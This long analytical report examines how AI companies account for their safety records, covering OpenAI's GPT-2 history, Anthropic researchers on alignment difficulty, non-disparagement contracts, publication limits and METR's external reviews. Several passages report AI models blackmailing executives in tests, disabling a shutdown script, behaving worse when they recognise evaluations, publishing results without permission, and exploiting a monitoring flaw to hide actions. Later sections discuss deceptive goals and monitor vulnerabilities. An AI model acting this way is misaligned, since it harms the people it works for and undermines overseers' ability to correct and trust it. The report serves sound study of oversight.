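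Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied to the statement on X. He praised most of it but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, said that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to come suddenly. According to him, OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was the approach the company now presented as new.

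OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model and the source code because it feared misuse. It gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter calling for the model's release. OpenAI released a partial version about six months after the announcement and the full model several months later.

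This record supports Brundage on what OpenAI did. In 2025 the company mentioned that it "initially didn't release the model" but left out the releases that followed. There is less evidence about motives, since Brundage can't speak for everyone involved, and some of his colleagues may have seen the release as a rehearsal for more dangerous models. But OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason, which helps his case. People can misuse a text generator whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually, and a rehearsal makes sense in both cases.

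Brundage cared about the history because it affects the burden of proof. If the caution of 2019 came from a mistaken theory, people who raise concerns now may seem alarmist unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's statement is more careful than his criticism suggests. The company warned against assuming "alignment by default", wanted to act before risks fully materialize, and said it might limit a risky model to trusted users. But all of this concerned the future, and OpenAI presented its one example of past caution as the product of an outdated view.

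OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's questions. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told her that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would change so little from one release to the next. OpenAI's 2026 decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like its caution in 2019 than the approach it recommended in 2025.

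### Two Anthropic researchers on how hard alignment is

Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) adapts a document he wrote for colleagues about a month earlier. Leike published *Alignment is not solved* soon afterwards, in January 2026, with a more hopeful subtitle about alignment increasingly looking solvable.

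Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he worries that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. For example, people can still check a model's work by reading it, and the reasoning of most misaligned models found so far revealed the misalignment. He uses a chart by Chris Olah, an Anthropic cofounder, that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other feats. If developers only have to train away bad behavior they can see, the task is like building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo Moon program, or even close to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

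In early 2024 he gave a talk on three ways that models could become misaligned, with the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Route to misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model learned to imitate | 10–15% | The main problem so far, but only in an easy form |
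| Heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and developers have barely met it |

Hubinger didn't combine these figures. If the three routes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been between 32% and 43% in 2024. Lowering only the first estimate reduces this to between 29% and 39%, so the good news about pretraining changes the total very little.

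He begins his argument for the third route with the money companies could make from an AI that runs a business for years. Training a model to do this rewards it for gathering resources and influence, and the model probably needs consistent long-term goals to do it well. A model with such goals has a reason to behave well during training so that its developers don't change those goals. Once it does, rewards based on results no longer push its goals in any direction.

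Leike wrote about the same danger, that models could learn harmful intermediate aims and become deceptive. Although some early models were worrying, he is reassured that alignment has largely held up while developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. Hubinger doesn't think this has tested the third route, because by late 2025 developers had done little training on long tasks in the real world. Their disagreement is mostly about how strong the evidence so far is. The July 2026 agents, which kept going after they should have stopped, give Hubinger's view some support, though they were pursuing test scores and not secret goals of their own.

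A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* agreed more with Leike. The commenter thought the way developers build today's models had already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization, and that this was evidence about the hard parts of alignment.

Leike and Hubinger agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both think researchers are still working on the easy version of the problem, and Leike is one of the 19 people Hubinger thanked for comments. Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" to have AI take over alignment research, which Leike has long favored. But Hubinger thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because they can't judge an automated researcher's work on problems they have never studied.

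Anthropic's official findings at the time, on sabotage risk in October 2025 and on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, were mostly reassuring but covered only particular models. Hubinger and Leike could both accept these findings. But someone who read only the findings could take low risk today to mean low expected risk in the future, a mistake Hubinger warns against in his post. His post doesn't include the tests and arguments behind Anthropic's findings.

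In its 2023 statement, Anthropic declined to predict how hard alignment would be. Hubinger gives some indication of what its staff think, because he puts his own view close to the one labeled "Anthropic" on Olah's chart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, recommends Leike's newsletter because he is one of the people who will judge whether the technical problems have been solved. His optimism could therefore affect Anthropic's decisions even if it never appears in an official document.

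### Hilton's post and his later reassessments

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a forum post published the same week of August 2022 as OpenAI's alignment plan, OpenAI employee Hilton (2022) estimated that about 100 researchers at the company worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The forum writer who later counted about 7 alignment researchers included only those working on scalable alignment, whereas Hilton's 30 also included people working on OpenAI's current models.

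Hilton also explained why OpenAI had underinvested in interpretability, which the plan had admitted without giving a reason. Most of this work had stopped when Olah, who led it, left to cofound Anthropic. Hilton thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment and guessed, with great uncertainty, that if he had to choose between slowing down and speeding up its capabilities work, he would slow it down. The plan is the better source on what OpenAI intended to do, since Hilton said he wasn't giving a full explanation or evaluation of its strategy.

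Some of his corrections were less informative. He quoted a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, to show that the company understood the danger of a race. The quotation shows what OpenAI had promised, but his being an insider adds little to it. He also rejected the claim that most of OpenAI's alignment staff had left for Anthropic, because none of the seven members of the main alignment team went there. A commenter objected that this was literally true but misleading, because many people who cared about safety had worked in other roles and then left.

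Hilton added a note that the split was more complicated than he could explain. In a December 2023 review, he called mentioning the split his main regret and said readers had found the post more defensive than he intended. He also thought the post was somewhat obsolete by then, mainly because OpenAI had since explained its approach better.

In March 2026 he wrote that many of the post's claims no longer held and that he had given up many of its opinions. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make "misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". He referred readers to a May 2024 retrospective on whether the post had been accurate in 2022, which he still roughly endorsed, though his views had become somewhat more negative.

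The warning is more credible because Hilton had once defended the company in public. But he gave no examples in the note, so the warning is harder to check than Brundage's complaint about a specific sentence. He also left the 2022 text in place and put the warning in a review linked at the top, which readers can easily miss.

### Why Anthropic ran the blackmail experiment

Researchers at Anthropic and three other organizations put 16 language models into fictional corporate situations. Each model had a mission, faced an immediate threat to it, and could remove the threat by blackmailing a colleague. The education company DeepLearning.AI described the study in *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* as a test of how models behave under pressure, and reported that all of the models committed blackmail, many of them consistently.

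Willison (2026) later quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team ran the study to have "something to describe to policymakers". The team wanted results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it. This remark adds the intended audience to the setup, list of models and code given in the published study.

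The result can still be true despite the remark, and other researchers can use the code to repeat the test, but the remark affects how much readers can infer from it about everyday use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 20 invented situations and the researchers publish only the more dramatic of the two. Their finding would be accurate, but readers would overestimate how often the model behaves badly. There is no evidence that Anthropic's team chose its situations this way, but anyone who wants a vivid result has a reason to do so.

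Hubinger openly stated a similar aim. He wrote that "model organisms", which Transformer describes as toy environments for studying misalignment in real models, are critical for producing evidence that the hard problems are real, which he said matters for convincing the rest of the world to invest in solving them. He also thinks over-the-top behavior such as blackmail comes from models imitating the bad AIs of fiction. He is more worried about future models that imitate what a real superintelligence might do, because they could hide their misalignment much better. If he is right, blackmail, the example easiest to explain to policymakers, illustrates the less serious danger.

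Willison doesn't name the person he quotes, so outsiders can't ask whether the rest of the team had the same aim. The researchers at the other three organizations may have had different reasons for taking part.

### Channels between the two

Each company also has at least one channel where its researchers can write on its behalf less formally than in a policy or a system card. The main ones are Google DeepMind's team newsletter on Substack, OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

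Google DeepMind's newsletter is the most useful of these for following one team over time, because the same people sign it and explain their choices. They speak with authority about their own team, but less so about Google, whose other groups share much of the safety work. OpenAI's blog is harder to interpret, because a signed essay there by the chief scientist, such as Pachocki's, is bound to affect what people think the company intends, even if OpenAI labels it informal.

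Anthropic's blog is the closest to a formal record, because its October 2025 sabotage report gave a verdict on risk that the company could be held to. The blog has less room for individual disagreement, and Hubinger and Leike published theirs on a forum and in a personal newsletter.

### What a forum adds and what it lacks

On a forum, readers can question a claim that a company page would leave unexplained. Hubinger wrote that he would probably trust the values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, if he had to choose between what each would want after knowing more and thinking longer. In the LessWrong comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he explained that the answer depended on details, such as whether to count a Claude that simply deferred to people. A reader replied that if deferring counted, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better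 than Claude. The exchange showed that the comparison was a loose impression and poor evidence about how hard alignment is.

Forums also encourage corrections. Commenters got OpenAI to add a missing point to *Hello World*, and Hilton has revised his assessment of his own post more than once. Company documents change too, as Anthropic's scaling policy did, but the company decides when and usually announces the change without publishing critics' comments beside it.

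However, staff posting on a forum can't commit their employer to anything, as Hubinger's assurance about Anthropic's conditions for a pause showed. They also can't tell readers everything. Hubinger once asked forum readers what Anthropic should do differently and promised to read every reply, but said he would probably answer none of them, to avoid revealing anything private.

### Do personal posts serve the employer?

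A personal post may also be good publicity. Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of Hilton's post, which ends by recommending the company as a great place to work on reducing existential risk. The forum essay *What just happened?* calls the post a "partial defense of OpenAI" and criticizes people in AI safety for having been slow to challenge the companies. A commenter at the time parodied Hilton's post with a similar list of misconceptions about a cigarette maker. Hubinger's gloomier post could also help Anthropic by making the company appear to take the danger seriously.

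Some posts also let a company benefit from a promise it never quite made, as employees' statements about Anthropic's scaling policy did. Karnofsky's post on the policy's new version defended his employer's decision but included doubts that were less convenient for the company.

The counterargument is strongest for general praise and weakest for details that embarrass the employer. OpenAI did not obviously benefit when readers learned that it had about three capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, or that one of its staff leaned toward slowing down. Altman and Murati evidently let those details through, or at least Hilton published them anyway. The odds of catastrophe that Hubinger gives are also poor advertising for a company that sells AI models.

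A reader can't judge the posts that staff decided not to write, and former staff have had particular reasons to stay silent. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a description of OpenAI's exit agreement, under which departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they ever criticized the company.

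## What limits candor

The exit agreement that Willison quoted became public because Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen a copy. It barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or who spoke out could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. A contract like this silences many of the people who could correct what a company writes about itself.

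### Contracts that forbid criticism

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to posts quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May 2024, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The exception applies to people whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticize. It may matter more than it seems, because senior staff are probably the most likely to negotiate such a promise, and they know the most about why plans changed.

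Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell who was still bound by it. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so. Suppose 100 people have left a company, 60 of them under a secret agreement, and 10 of the other 40 criticize it. Outsiders see 10 critics out of 100, but if all 40 announce that they are free, outsiders learn that a quarter of those who could criticize the company did so.

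Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed one in return for a cash payment when he left the company in mid-2022, after six months there. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Anthropic released him when he asked, but for about two years Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, could not criticize Anthropic or tell readers why.

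Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on LessWrong that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them since June 2024 and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These terms were milder than OpenAI's, since an employee who refused them gave up a payment rather than shares already earned. But McCandlish at first expressed regret only that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. When others objected, he said he wasn't denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements.

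In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work, told the BBC that the company's terms in principle barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. The same month, Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had left for the same reason, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He had formally complained about it in September, without result.

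IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 30 October an executive told staff Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Days later, a spokesperson said new contracts no longer restricted people after they left. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. Current employees call for it to remove the clause from existing contracts in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

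All three companies relaxed their terms, but they announced this only after other people had made the terms public.

### What whistleblower law covers

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. One Google DeepMind employee doubted that the company could enforce its clause but thought it would still intimidate people.

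Many useful corrections to a self-review would not qualify. For example, a former employee who reveals that a team abandoned a project for lack of chips may not be revealing a crime or a danger.

In a 2024 open letter, current and former AI company employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

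California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not a forum post that disputes the company's account of its research.

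### Papers that need approval

In *Career Update* (March 2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He blamed the company's leaders and praised his colleagues and managers. He chose not to publish the details of his internal complaints, so outsiders can't assess them. He was moving to Anthropic, which he thought shared his views on publishing security research, though he admitted that it might not give everyone the assurances it had given him.

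A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported similar complaints from seven current and former scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they said Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive position. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals.

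Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the newspaper the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They said it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, which suggests that the company wanted to avoid public quarrels with rivals as well as make Google look good.

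The safety team has still published unflattering findings about Gemini since then. Its papers describe a model that disabled a shutdown script, a model that resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and models that behaved worse when they recognized an evaluation. The company can therefore approve such work, at least from safety researchers. Nobody outside the company can compare these papers with the ones it delayed or rejected.

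Google has also been late with a safety report. At an international summit in 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how developers built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. It had labeled the release a preview, but the public could already use the model.

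### Redactions and trade secrets

Anthropic gives unusually specific reasons for removing text from its safety documents. It redacts its roadmap partly to protect sensitive intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defenses. Its stated reasons for redacting Risk Reports are legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors.

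Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. Someone who knows exactly which requests a classifier misses can write requests that get past it, and Google DeepMind found that adaptive attackers could already defeat its probes. Withholding intellectual property mainly protects the company. Unless Anthropic labels each redaction with its reason, readers can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its lead over competitors.

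Safety research is also hard to separate from commercial research. Carlini argues that companies should publish safety research because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. At Anthropic, he wrote, staff treat safety as research to share but keep the methods for training the best models private. Alignment training belongs in both categories. RLHF, for example, made models both better behaved and easier to sell. OpenAI also had both a safety reason and a commercial one for hiding o1-preview's reasoning, and Pachocki disclosed both. But a company with two reasons for secrecy can truthfully give only the more flattering one.

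### Lawsuits, politicians and share offerings

In June 2026, Anthropic was suing the US government over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it on national security grounds. That month the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone in response. According to Sherwood News, officials had given Anthropic spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic played down the jailbreak as narrow and said the same technique could affect other companies' models, including GPT-5.5.

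Anthropic may well have been right, but a company in that position has a strong reason to describe a weakness as small, because the government could use a more candid account against it. Lawmakers can also use a company's disclosures against it, as Rep. Casar's office did when it criticized Anthropic's monitoring after the company reported its July incidents.

A share offering puts further pressure on candor, since investors can sue over misleading statements and companies usually have lawyers check what they publish. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic's planned offering, Hubinger publicly supported a departing colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence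 under human control. Many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or a deliberate attempt to market the company through fear.

The offering evidently didn't stop Hubinger from speaking, but the reaction may discourage others. People who suspect a warning is marketing will take it less seriously, even if it's sincere.

### Silence, vagueness and credit

These pressures can leave things out of a review, make it vague, or lead a company to take more credit than it deserves.

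One omission is Google DeepMind's work on safeguards. Shah and Farquhar say that their team contributes to this work "less centrally" than to risk assessment and that most of it is unpublished, but they don't say why. They may be protecting the safeguards from attackers or Google's methods from rivals, or nobody may have had time to write the work up. Security doesn't prevent publishing some of it, since a paper on Gemini's probes has been published. Shah and Farquhar do at least disclose the omission, so readers can ask about it.

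Coxon accused the companies of vagueness. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He didn't name any of them, so his claim is hard to check.

The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". Nobody can tell from these labels whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. The new rating doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate, which covers a decade and includes models that don't exist yet.

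Anthropic's public statement in September, after Coxon's resignation, was just as general. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and had been the first to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the statement doesn't address Hubinger's claim that there is no plan for superintelligence.

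Anthropic's February 2026 explanation of its scaling policy is the clearest example of a company claiming credit. Anthropic described the policy's successes with phrases such as "Our RSP did incentivize us" and "Our RSP did encourage other AI companies". It attributed the policy's problems to ambiguous capability thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that were very hard for one company to meet alone.

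Each cause is real, but Anthropic chose the thresholds and wrote the requirements. It also chose a strategy that relied on governments to act in time, and the political climate explains why that strategy failed but not why the company chose it. Anthropic admitted that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It wrote nothing comparable about its forecast of government action, or about some critics' argument that its leaders had helped create the lack of political will.

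Google DeepMind's claim to have "significantly influenced" interpretability research is a milder example, because the team named its predecessors in an earlier post.

### The case for some secrecy

A defender of the companies could say most of these limits are ordinary. Bloomberg noted that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, and that OpenAI's staff objected mainly to the agreements being tied to their shares. Companies in other industries also review papers before publication. All three AI companies have also loosened their contracts, even if late.

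Former staff still speak out. Josh Engels, who worked on Google DeepMind's probes, announced in September 2026 that he had left its safety team for the evaluator METR, and warned that AI could cause immense harm within five years. But his statement, like most recent resignation statements, was about the whole field and its pace. Liguori and Kirsch had to risk breaching their contracts to criticize Google itself.

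The best evidence that the limits are modest is that the companies have published findings against their own interest. OpenAI reported a substantial loss of monitorability in its flagship model and described training that had rewarded an agent for breaking in to copy an answer. Anthropic withdrew its reassuring explanation of its July incidents. Some of these disclosures followed events that outsiders would have noticed anyway, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. But Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known.

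These disclosures make it hard to believe that lawyers or executives remove everything damaging. They give little idea of how much remains unpublished.

### Five tests of a review

Since readers can't see what a company has left out, they have to judge a review by its form. Five questions help:

1. Did the company set the target before it knew the result?
2. Does it state the failure in terms that someone could check?
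3. Does it blame itself where the fault is its own?
4. Does it stop doing something as a result?
5. Can outsiders check the account?

The table applies them to Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of its scaling policy, its October 2026 entry retiring the alignment goal, and OpenAI's July 2026 post on long-running models.

| Test | Google DeepMind, autoencoders | Anthropic, scaling policy | Anthropic, alignment goal | OpenAI, long-running models |
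|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target set first? | Partly: the team reported its prediction along with the result | Partly: the policy came first, but the post describes its aims in retrospect | Yes: goal and deadline published months earlier | No: the post began with unexpected behavior |
| Failure checkable? | Yes: scores for each method | Partly: clear on what failed, with no measure of "consensus" | No: "not as extensively as we had intended" | Partly: specific incidents, but no rates |
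| Blames itself? | Partly: the team admitted "tactical errors" only in December | Partly: admits misjudging the thresholds, also blames politics | No: gives no cause for the shortfall | Mostly: its tests missed the behavior |
| Something stops? | Yes: most work on the method | Yes, but what ended was a promise to pause | Yes, but what ended was a safety goal and a routine check | For a time: access paused, then restored |
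| Outsiders can check? | Largely: public test data and a related independent dataset study | Partly: policy texts are public, effects inside the company are not | Little: the old wording is public, the training data is not | Partly: one incident left a public trail |

Google DeepMind's post is the most candid, partly because a research method is easier to measure than a policy. The company also had little to lose by admitting that the method's results were disappointing.

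Both of Anthropic's documents show why it matters what a team or company stops doing. Dropping a failing method frees people for better work, while a company that drops a commitment or a check on itself may have good reasons but also reduces its own burden. Anthropic dropped its routine check of training data, and it reports that a recent repeat on a sample again flagged nothing, which gives that decision some support.

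OpenAI's post is strongest on the model that published its results without permission. Anyone can trace what followed, because six later record submissions to the public benchmark, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 made during another company's test, cite those results.

The evidence for OpenAI's new safeguards is much thinner. The company replayed a small set of past situations and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehavior. It didn't say how many cases of misbehavior there were, so readers can't calculate the catch rate. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that a replayed model won't necessarily misbehave in the same way again. OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but named no outside reviewer who had confirmed this.

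A review can do well on most of these questions and still omit the most damaging fact. OpenAI's web summary of the Hugging Face attack, for example, left out the alert of 27 June.

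## Checks by outsiders

OpenAI's web summary of the Hugging Face attack left out an alert, which readers could notice only because the company's technical report included it. Outsiders need access to a company's internal records to find something it has left out of every public document. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give a few organizations this access, but the companies choose which organizations get it and negotiate what they can publish.

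### The pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic wanted to practice because its scaling policy would require this kind of argument for more capable models. It published the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an independent review by METR.

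Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was low but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. A model that can't conceal a complicated plan may still recognize a test, or favor a bad goal, without writing anything down. Anthropic's case relied heavily on alignment tests, which are less informative if the model silently recognizes them. METR thought this was unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the concern lowered METR's confidence only slightly. The concern was reasonable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its ability to recognize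 tests.

METR also gave little weight to audits in which people and AI systems found flaws planted in a model. The flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rare or subtle ones.

The review's most useful result came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model's chain of thought directly. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues wrote that working with the reviewers had also supported changes to training meant to make reasoning easier to monitor.

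An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, largely because Anthropic had fixed the others. METR and Anthropic therefore agreed partly because METR had helped improve the report, and readers never saw the report's original draft.

METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with them. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

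### The Risk Reports of 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic again revised its text during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions.

In May, METR was harsher about one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

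METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. But it said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Similarly reassuring evidence from outside Anthropic may not be available for later models.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a less extreme danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. By the August Risk Report, this had become the main question.

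*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

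In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development can apply to a model that has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

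The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused more than half of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. That is close enough to 2 to make it a serious question whether the threshold has been met, but METR's figures don't settle it.

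#### How much the public can check

A second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), accompanied these findings. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

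McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speedup could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

The public now has to trust METR. Some of its evidence was of a kind it had criticized in May. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR also had benchmark scores and other data, but so much is redacted that outsiders can't judge how heavily it relied on each.

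METR's reviews don't cover all of each Risk Report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. The reports gave the public an account of the agents' behavior that OpenAI had not written, but they covered only 7 to 13 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's technical report for information about the earlier warnings.

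In a separate, deeper review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. This was important because the monitors were OpenAI's main response to the July attack.

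OpenAI said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes. The organizations gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

### OpenAI's four assessors

When Amodei promised on 12 September to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The table gives the terms that thezvi quotes or reports.

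| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a wider study of monitors is not yet final |
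| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a longer study planned for early 2027 |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

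Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing OpenAI's claims about itself. Apollo will check whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards, whether hard tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI has published reassuring statements on the last point, including a finding that Astra showed no sign of hiding reasoning it needed for a task.

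#### Redactions and attestation

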